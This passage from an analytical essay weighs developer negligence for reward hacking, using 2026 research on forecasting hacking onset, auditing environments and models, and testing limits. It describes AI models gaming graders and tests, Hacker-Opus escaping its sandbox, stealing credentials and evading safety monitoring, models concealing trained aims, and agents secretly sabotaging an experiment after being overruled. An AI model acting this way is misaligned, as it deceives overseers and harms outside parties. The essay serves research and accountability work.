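|---|---|---|
| SimHack, fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe itself | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all eight recipes in the right order. The simulation beat real runs of the same recipe, probably because onset varies so much between repeats that the median of five runs is a noisy guide to the next five. The advantage was smaller for early onsets, where both methods did about equally well at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset. Both had an error of exactly zero for one recipe with a low learning rate, perhaps because no run reached onset and Deng and colleagues then recorded the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

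The ten reference runs for the forecasts took about 133 hours of processor time on A100 chips, less than three runs of the larger model would need. The simulator also needs the starting probabilities for each problem, which the researchers estimated for the loophole in this test by sampling every problem 1,024 times. This took about a million rollouts, 17 times as many as in an average training run, but sampling takes less compute than training, and one set of samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model.

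Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose between curricula, the orders in which a model meets its training problems. They designed several by hand and trained models on the four with the best simulated results. On average, hacking took 96.6% longer to become dominant than with four standard orderings, and before that point the models also solved slightly more problems honestly. The loophole was still there, though, so hacking might still take over in a long enough run.

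The method's limits affect how much developers can foresee with it. The researchers had planted both loopholes, so they could write a detector for each, and the simulator can't forecast a hack that the detector would label as correct. The models were small, and the step from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters is far smaller than the step to a frontier model. All the tasks were programming problems of one type, and the reference runs drew on the same pool of problems as the runs they were used to predict.

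Unlike the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, SimHack isn't a finished product yet, so it would be harsh to call a developer negligent in late 2026 merely for not using it. But a developer can hardly say the hacking came as a surprise if its own forecast put the onset at step 150 and it trained for 1,000 steps without closing the loophole.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the date

A higher rate of hacking before training does not always mean an earlier onset. Deng and colleagues found cases in which a model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when they changed the curriculum, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem.

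One reason is that a model can take longer to learn a hack when it can also earn reward from honest work. Prime Intellect varied the main task while keeping the secret bonus the same. The task was to write a short text that met up to nine conditions, such as containing exactly five sentences, and the secret word was "silver". When the model had to meet all nine conditions to earn anything for the task, it almost never did, and half of its texts contained "silver" after 38 steps. When only the easiest condition counted, the model met it from the start, and "silver" appeared in half of its texts after 47 steps. When seven conditions each earned partial credit, the model could keep improving at the task, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of its texts.

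This result differs from that of Lyu and colleagues, whose model never hacked on easy problems, because the two experiments rewarded hacks differently. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the reward for the task, so once every text got full marks for the task, only the bonus could make one text's reward higher than another's. In the maths experiment, a hack got no more reward than a correct answer, so it had little advantage on easy problems. A developer should therefore check whether the reward for a hack replaces the honest reward or is added to it.

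Hacks also spread unevenly from one problem to another. With visible example tests, most of the rollouts that passed only those examples were at first ordinary wrong programs. Programs that listed the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. In contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than expected. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, but hacks spread quickly in their environments, perhaps because the same trick worked on every problem.

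Training commonly starts with easy problems, but in Deng and colleagues' runs this order led to an earlier onset of reward hacking than many of the alternatives. They suggest that it concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already found.

### Warning signs during a run

A poor forecast does less damage if the developer can tell during training that reward hacking is about to take over. The hacking rate can stay low until shortly before it climbs, so watching it may give little warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier sign in a 14-billion-parameter coding model they trained on tests with three known loopholes.

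At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and why. Their warning score is the share of solutions for which the model's answers showed a clear grasp of all three points. The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacks in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

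The score helped predict later hacking even when the model rarely hacked. Some saved versions with high scores hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts, but 20 steps later they hacked in 37%. Versions with low scores that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts reached only 25%. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the data, and they knew the three loopholes in advance, so a developer shouldn't expect a 40-step warning in every run.

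Their most useful result for judging diligence is that a model returned to hacking faster after its reward had been fixed and then broken again. When they switched a hacking model to an accurate reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score hardly changed. After 80 steps they switched back to the faulty tests, and the model reached 25% hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So if a developer fixes a loophole halfway through a run and keeps training the same model, the model may exploit the next loophole sooner, at least if the two loopholes are similar. A developer that had seen the first episode in its own logs could not call the second unforeseeable.

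### Does hacking grow with scale?

In 2022, Pan and colleagues reported that more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more than weaker ones did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the amount of optimisation affects the result. They trained models against a proxy reward learned from preferences and scored them with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for human judgement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises that work as finding that the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, then fell beyond some distance because the model was exploiting errors in the proxy.

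Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to this law. If *K* measures the distance and *M* is the number of comparisons used to learn the proxy, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Moving the model further than the data can support brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy. The formula fits the experiments closely, but they selected or reweighted sampled answers and didn't include a full training run. The formula also describes only average quality, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop optimising but not to identify what a model would do instead of the task.

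Newer studies do not consistently find that reward hacking increases with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and finds that the gap is smaller for stronger models but never zero. Part of that gap is ordinary incompetence, since a weak model can fit the visible tests without any trickery. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, but its 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time with clean data and the better of two reward designs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that scaling up to 14 billion parameters made no real difference in simple grid-based games.

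These results make sense if capability has two effects. A stronger model solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from hacking, but it can also find hacks that a weaker one can't. Which effect is larger would then depend on how hard the tasks are, and developers tend to make tasks harder as models improve.

The type of training may predict reward hacking better than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds much more hacking in the one that had reinforcement learning for reasoning. This agrees with the comparison of four model pairs by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. A developer can't assume that its next model will hack more or less just because it is bigger.

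### What a model that hacks does elsewhere

The harm described so far is mostly a bad coding model, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also lead to broader misbehavior. They told a model about three known hacks, either in its prompt or through made-up documents added to its training data. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to those hacks, and it learned to use them. According to later accounts of the work, the model also misbehaved on tasks that had nothing to do with the hacks, where it pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones.

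Several groups have since tried to reproduce this with models whose weights are public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed the original method closely. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov left out the hints. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Beigi and colleagues ran a standard set of misalignment questions on the saved versions of their own models.

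| Experiment | Models | How the model learned of the hacks | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Prompts, documents or both | Present but inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | By trial and error | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Prompts, in some runs after documents | Rose as hacking took hold |
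| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | By trial and error | Rose during training |

Golechha and colleagues saw reward hacking in most of their settings. Broader misalignment was much less consistent, and the highest combined misalignment score they list for any model is 14.8%. Much of that score came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by falsely reporting a human colleague for breaking the rules. The model with the highest score made the false report 71% of the time, but most models did so much less often.

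The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained learned to hack readily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying a hack, and it sometimes replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Training made the models essentially no more misaligned on six tests from the original study. Yudelson and Ivanov also told the models during training that hacking was terrible, hoping that disobeying would make them more misaligned, but it didn't.

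Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents in the earlier experiments may have taught models to think of reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a bad character, while models that find hacks for themselves might learn a set of useful tricks instead. The results from Beigi and colleagues suggest this isn't the full explanation, since misalignment rose in their model even without hints. The models may also differ in susceptibility, because earlier work found emergent misalignment to be especially strong in Qwen models. But GPT-OSS and Kimi can also become broadly misaligned when researchers train them directly on bad examples.

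In Jose and Stastny's runs, only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. The timing fits a causal link, although hacking and misalignment could both rise for some shared reason.

The remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found most reliable is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks but has less reason to associate hacking with being bad. When Jose and Stastny tested this remedy, misalignment stayed at about the level of models that never hacked, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. When Jose and Stastny instead put the same message into documents before training, the models said they approved of hacking but ended up more misaligned than models without the documents. A developer that relies on this remedy should therefore measure its effect on the model it plans to release.

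### Hacker-Opus

Most of these experiments used a small number of hacks or models well below the frontier. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a test much closer to a real training run. They trained a Claude Opus-class model, which they named Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider it a plausible stand-in for a model the company might have produced had it not worked hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

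The model learned to reward hack. In simulated tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked both internal systems and other organisations' computers to obtain an answer key. In one simulation it carried on after describing the outside target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice when that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score.

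The researchers also found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or seeking reward beyond the current episode (the single task in progress). The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader and misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward, so normal behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests. Comparing the two versions doesn't by itself separate the effect of hackable environments from the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the attacks took place in simulations that a company designed itself. Given these limits, the researchers reasonably claim only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real cybersecurity incidents of 2026.

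Models trained for actual products also show signs of a milder form of the same concern with scores. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is much less serious than attacking someone's computers, but it is what one would expect to see first if training were pushing models toward such attacks.

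The experiments make some later harms much more foreseeable than others. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broad misalignment, including sabotage of research, but attempts to reproduce it have had conflicting results, and Hacker-Opus didn't show it. The evidence better supports a narrower prediction, that a model with a long history of rewarded hacks will break rules to get a score when it can see one. Yudelson and Ivanov's results are consistent with this, because their models also hacked more on new tasks with an obvious reward. Even on those tasks, the models hacked inconsistently and often gave up after the first exploit they thought of.

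In the packing-machine case, the check on the emergency stop functioned as a grader. If the developer's logs showed heavy test editing in training, an agent that rewrote the factory's check was behaving much as the developer had already seen. The same would apply if the agent had stolen a supervisor's password to approve its own update, at least for a frontier developer that released it after August 2026. If the agent had instead resisted being switched off, with no score at stake, Hacker-Opus would be of little help to the worker's lawyer.

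A developer's lawyer could still point to the failed replications and argue that the chance of serious harm was small. Under the Hand formula, a small chance may be enough to establish negligence, because the possible losses from an agent that attacks other organisations' computers are very large and fall mostly on strangers. Acting early also takes the least effort. A developer that finds frequent hacking halfway through a run can stop, repair the environment and return to a version saved before the hacking began, instead of trying to train the hacking out of the model.

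## Searching training environments and trained models before release

A harmful strategy is discoverable (grade 4 on the five-grade scale) if a search at reasonable cost would have revealed it. Applying this grade requires knowing what searches cost and what they miss, and researchers measured much of both in 2026. A developer would normally check that its tasks can be solved, look for loopholes in the graders, and compare the model's scores with those from a hidden grader. It would then read transcripts during training and test the model at the end. Most of the measurements come from public coding benchmarks, but benchmark tasks have the same parts as training tasks, and some of the task collections tested are also used as training data.

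### Checking that tasks can be solved

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models are far more likely to break rules when they can't complete a task by permitted means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives much the same reason for asking outside evaluators to confirm that every security exercise has a solution.

Faulty tasks are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. In some, the tests require details that the instructions never mention, so a correct solution can fail. OpenAI also audited problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, though the rate for the whole benchmark is probably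 lower.

The easiest check is to run a known correct solution and an empty one through the grader. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, describes a stricter version in which the relevant tests had to fail before the reference solution was applied and pass afterwards. The results also had to be the same in eight reruns, which exposes tests that pass or fail by chance.

This check takes little more than computer time, but a task can pass it even if nobody could solve the task from the instructions. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app". The instructions didn't mention dropping the ending, but the reference solution dropped it, so the test required "Sample" and the reference solution passes every time.

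To catch such cases, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had a second engineer solve each task whose instructions had been revised, using only the text. Automated audits had flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, about two hours per task. The whole project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. If audits flagged the same share of 10,000 training tasks and each review took as long, the reviews would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years of one engineer's time. A frontier laboratory can easily afford that, but a small firm would have to check a sample.

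*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) automates part of this search. One model reads the instructions and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of what the program should do. Another model translates the tests into the same language. A proof checker then confirms, where it can, that no program could satisfy both the specification and the translated tests.

The method was tested on coding tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it identified about 57% of the broken tasks, wrongly cleared 8.1%, and returned "inconclusive" on 34.9%. When the same model simply gave its opinion, it identified about 60%, wrongly cleared 39.8%, and never returned "inconclusive". The method therefore didn't find more of the broken tasks, but it showed engineers which third still needed a person to look at them. On real conflicts from public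 software projects, it identified nine of 22.

If these checks miss an impossible task, it may show up when several strong models fail it in the same way. Dan and colleagues flagged 161 tasks by auditing the instructions, tests and reference solutions, and another 39 by running four agent setups and examining why they failed.

### Looking for loopholes in the grader

A developer can ask a capable model to earn the reward without doing the task, and see whether it succeeds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* with a tool called BenchJack, which they ran on ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. The researchers also published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers, such as whether the agent and the grader are properly separated.

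The number of loopholes a search finds depends heavily on which model does the attacking. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gave two models the same instructions for attacking 49 coding tasks. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8%. Both models saw part of the reference solution, which a model in training wouldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0%.

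A developer should record which model it used to search for loopholes, since finding none may only mean that the model was too weak. Frontier developers have a further problem, because by the end of training the new model may be better at finding loopholes than any model they used beforehand.

Rajan also shows why attacks need checking. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. Even the simplest counts vary between papers. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report that 16% of tasks in five benchmarks were hackable. Bercovich and colleagues put the figure at 18%, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) puts it at 22%. All three report 3,632 successful hacks, so the difference seems to come from how they count tasks that appear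 in more than one benchmark.

Some of these flaws have already affected training. Rajan tested 873 solutions from a public set used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Reviewing models judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login system. No person labelled these cases. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong, bringing the number rejected by at least one of the two reviews to 92. Testing all 873 solutions cost $45.88 in fees, not counting Rajan's time, so few developers could argue that a basic search was too expensive.

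Repairing a loophole can create new faults. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. If nobody had noticed, these faulty tests would have made their tasks impossible. In one run, a model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but running the new tests confirmed only one fix.

Zhong and colleagues deal with this by giving three models different jobs. A hacker attacks the grader, a fixer blocks the attack, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the fix is rejected. Using the fairly weak Gemini 3 Flash for the attacks and fixes, they reduced the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor code. On a more varied set of 77 command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%. The KernelBench tasks all share one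 grader, which probably made them easier to protect. To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution instead of a solver model, and the fixer blocked a legitimate programming method without anyone noticing at first.

Developers can also search for weak grading by corrupting correct answers in known ways and checking whether the grader still accepts them. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an attacking agent failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished, but corrupted answers exposed weak grading in 5 of 40. *Veritas* (2026) applies related tests to six benchmarks. In one, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one in 27 of 82 tasks. In another, the model used as a judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

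*Gaia2* (2026) also tests its grader with altered versions of correct solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model still exploited a weakness in an early version of the grader by producing text that overwhelmed the judge model. When a search for loopholes misses one, training often reveals it.

### Comparing scores with a hidden grader

Developers can score a model's work with both the grader it sees in training and a hidden grader that uses a different method. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign that the model is learning to satisfy the visible grader without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses a hidden grader that recomputes the correct answer where the agent can't see it, and separately uses the logs to count exploits.

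*MiMo-V2.6* describes a version of this search that developers can run before training. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing model then works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt, and compares its verdict with the reward. The tests may be too weak if a rewarded solution looks wrong, or too strict if an unrewarded one looks right. Most of the resources go to running the extra attempts and building a second way to judge the work.

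The comparison can miss hacks that lead to correct work. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the website, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A hidden grader might have exposed the other 114 if the model had run without network access. But the model could apparently solve the 237 without copying, so comparing scores would not have revealed that it had copied those answers too.

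Both graders can also miss the same flaw, especially if the same engineer wrote them from the same reference solution. The people who have to work with the output may then be the first to notice. In one of Xiaomi's experiments, coding models under pressure to pass tests increasingly hid errors and relaxed input checks. Audits from a software maintainer's viewpoint revealed this, even though the code was passing more tests.

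Developers also need to avoid optimising for the hidden score. If they keep choosing the training settings that improve it, the score gradually stops being an independent check.

### Reading the training transcripts

A long training run is a much larger search for loopholes than any audit, however thorough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that audited its environments before launch and then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments had leaked answers, and others contained broken tasks, including problems with no instructions.

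Xiaomi repeatedly had a model attack its training environments and fixed the exploits found, until the model could find no more. The company still audited transcripts throughout training and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts. This is a good result, but each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so there could still have been up to 500 confirmed hacks per step, plus any that the audits missed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), from another developer, describes a similar combination of fixed rules and model judges, with confirmed hacks excluded from training.

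Reviewing every transcript takes a lot of computing power, and someone has to examine the suspicious cases. Using the results as a penalty can reward a model for escaping notice instead of behaving well. Anthropic says it modified a new classifier for its training environments to avoid encouraging this. For the same reason, it would be sensible to keep at least one form of review out of the reward, though this recommendation is based more on judgement than on measurements.

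### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic described its searches in an account dated 31 August 2026. The company had been monitoring training for undesirable behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it discovered only late in training that the model tended to hack its rewards. By 2026 it was using automated reviews to check all its environments before and during training runs.

In February, that monitoring led Anthropic to discard three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments.

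By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to decide on each flagged one. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because that could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced this to several configuration errors in software that had become disorganized over time.

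In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software and the review process while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. It reinstated an environment only after fixing it, and required a new certification before using it in another run.

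Some human reviewers dismissed real flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 60 sound ones. The reviewers then face 150 flags, 40% of which are false. If they wrongly dismiss one in five of the real flags, 18 flawed environments stay in training in addition to the 10 the monitor missed, which nearly triples the total from 10 to 28.

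Reviewers need to be able to reject flags. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, but they had to record whether each claim held and cite the exact line that settled it. High-priority flags got a second, independent review. OpenAI assigned five engineers to each suspect SWE-Bench Pro task, and they found 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 found by its automated process. Anthropic says it is tightening its own criteria for dismissing a flag.

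When judging foreseeability, a wrongly dismissed flag counts against a developer more than no flag, because it shows that the developer had the information. This moves the problem from discoverable (grade 4) to observed (grade 1). That could tempt a company not to look, but grade 4 limits the benefit, because the developer is still responsible for what it would have found with a search that takes little effort.

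Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents and that gaps in it contributed to those that happened. Its experiment with Hacker-Opus makes both plausible but doesn't show how much difference the freeze made.

### Auditing the trained model

Some problems only become visible in the trained model. To test whether auditors could detect such a problem, Anthropic researchers gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

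The aim concerned reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings and used as graders. The researchers wrote fake documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. After training on those documents, the model learned to exploit 47 of the errors. It then began exploiting the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

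The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Each successful team found the training documents about the errors. The fastest used a tool for inspecting the model's internals, but a simpler text search would have led to the same documents.

An outside auditor usually has only the access the fourth team had, so a developer can't rely much on an outside audit that finds no problems. But the contest doesn't show that full access normally works, because three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. A few documents also stated the key facts plainly, whereas a habit learned from millions of rewards might not be described in any document. On the other hand, most models haven't been trained specifically to hide their aims,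 which may make them easier to audit.

Developers can't hold a contest for every release, so they increasingly use automated audits. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic created, an auditing model sets up a situation and interacts with the model under test over many turns. Another model or the developer's researchers then review the transcript. Bloom, a companion tool, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has since connected the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

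Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to place 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. Each acted as a research agent that had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many of those ten still interfered without permission but told the team.

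These rates describe behaviour in one scenario, which the researchers had refined by looking for failures in particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates don't measure how often Petri misses a dangerous model. Measuring that requires models with known faults, and Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, for this purpose. Anthropic also reports that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly.

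Audits seem less likely to catch subtler faults. Hacker-Opus looked aligned in ordinary audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Bloom doesn't need to know the right answer in advance to score a model, so its scores alone can't show how often it misses faults. A developer can't use any of these results to quote a single detection rate for its own audit.

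### What a clean result allows

Clean tests of a finished model have the same limit as rollouts without a hack: after *n* of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^1,000, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

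The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top row applies to each of the ten models that never secretly sabotaged the experiment. Pooling their 200 runs would give a bound of 1.5% on the group's average rate of sabotage, but not on the rate for the one model a developer releases.

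How much 3,000 possible failures matter depends on the harm each could cause. They would hardly matter for a tool that names colour schemes. If the packing-machine agent could rewrite 3,000 emergency-stop checks, 1,000 clean tests would be far too few, and the developer would have to keep the agent away from those checks by other means.

These bounds assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the developer tests the packing-machine agent only on updates it can complete honestly, but in real factories 1% of updates fail a safety check that the agent has no permitted way to satisfy. If the agent rewrites the check in 20% of those cases, it will rewrite 2,000 checks per million updates, and the developer will never see this happen, however many times it runs the same tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap because they never included a security exercise that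 mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 tests are 100 small variations on each of ten scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in every variation, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%. If a developer retrains a model on the tests it failed and runs them again, a pass may only show that the model has learned those tests.

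A model that recognises tests poses a harder problem because it may behave differently in them than in real use. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and would behave well in those however it behaves in real use, only the other 100 provide information about its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, the results provide no bound.

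Developers don't know how often a model recognises a test, since it may not mention its suspicion. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, while models from other companies did so in at most two. Gemini behaved no better in those 12 runs, secretly sabotaging the experiment in 7 of them, compared with 4 of the other 8. The difference means little with so few runs, but the 7 cases of sabotage show that developers can't assume a model will behave well whenever it suspects a test.

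More realistic tests should help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for models to recognise, and the UK AI Security Institute built its own simulation of real deployments on top of Petri. In another study, Anthropic researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Recognition may not have been affecting the models' behaviour much, or the improved tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

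### How much searching is enough?

The list below sorts the searches into three tiers using the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. The tiers are a proposal, and a court could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

Tier 1 applies to anyone who trains a model with rewards, including a small firm that adapts a model to sort invoices. Tier 2, which adds searches, applies to developers whose models act on other people's systems or serve so many users that a rare failure would hurt many of them. Tier 3 applies to frontier developers and to anyone whose model could plausibly cause deaths on a large scale or losses in the billions.

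A developer's resources should affect how it searches more than whether it searches. A small firm can check a sample of tasks, pay an outside specialist, or use environments that others have already audited. If it can't afford the searches that a dangerous product calls for, it can withhold the permissions that make the product dangerous, such as control over emergency stops. Lack of money would therefore be a poor excuse for granting those permissions to a barely tested agent.

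| Tier | Search | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a correct solution and an empty one through every grader | Evidence: audits by OpenAI and Dan and colleagues found many faulty tasks |
| 1 | Have a capable model attack each type of grader, and confirm its hacks by running them | Evidence: Rajan found many flaws for modest fees |
| 1 | Read a sample of high-scoring transcripts, and look into sudden rises in reward | Evidence that training exposes flaws audits miss, from *Avalon-M1*; judgement on which transcripts to read |
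| 2 | Have someone solve a sample of tasks from the instructions alone | Evidence: reference solutions can pass tests that the instructions don't explain |
| 2 | Repeat the attack after each repair, with the strongest model available | Evidence: stronger attackers find more, and repairs often fail |
| 2 | Keep a hidden grader out of training | Evidence that visible scores can mislead; judgement on how strictly to separate the two |
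| 2 | Review all training transcripts automatically, and require written reasons and a second reviewer to dismiss a flag | Evidence from Anthropic that reviewers dismiss real flags; judgement that a second reviewer would help |
| 2 | Audit the trained model with the product's real prompts and tools | Evidence that this makes tests more realistic; judgement that it will reveal more harm |
| 3 | Give independent auditors access to the model's internals and training data | Limited evidence: one contest with four teams, run by Marks and colleagues |
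| 3 | Measure how often the audit misses planted faults | Judgement: without this, nobody can interpret a clean audit |
| 3 | Decide in advance what would stop a run, and keep earlier versions to return to | Evidence that a rollback is feasible, from Anthropic's in February; judgement on when to require one |
| 3 | Restrict what the model can reach if no affordable number of tests could show that the risk is low enough | Arithmetic for the limits of testing; judgement on how much risk to accept |

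## Applying the test to the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations, although nobody had told the models to attack outsiders. Both companies switch off some safeguards in these evaluations to measure what a model can do. The five-grade scale is based only on what a company knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it made a decision. Much of the best evidence comes from later investigations, so it is more useful for explaining the incidents than for showing that anyone should have foreseen them.

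### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and must build a working attack on a test machine. The agent proves that the attack worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it uses the given flaw.

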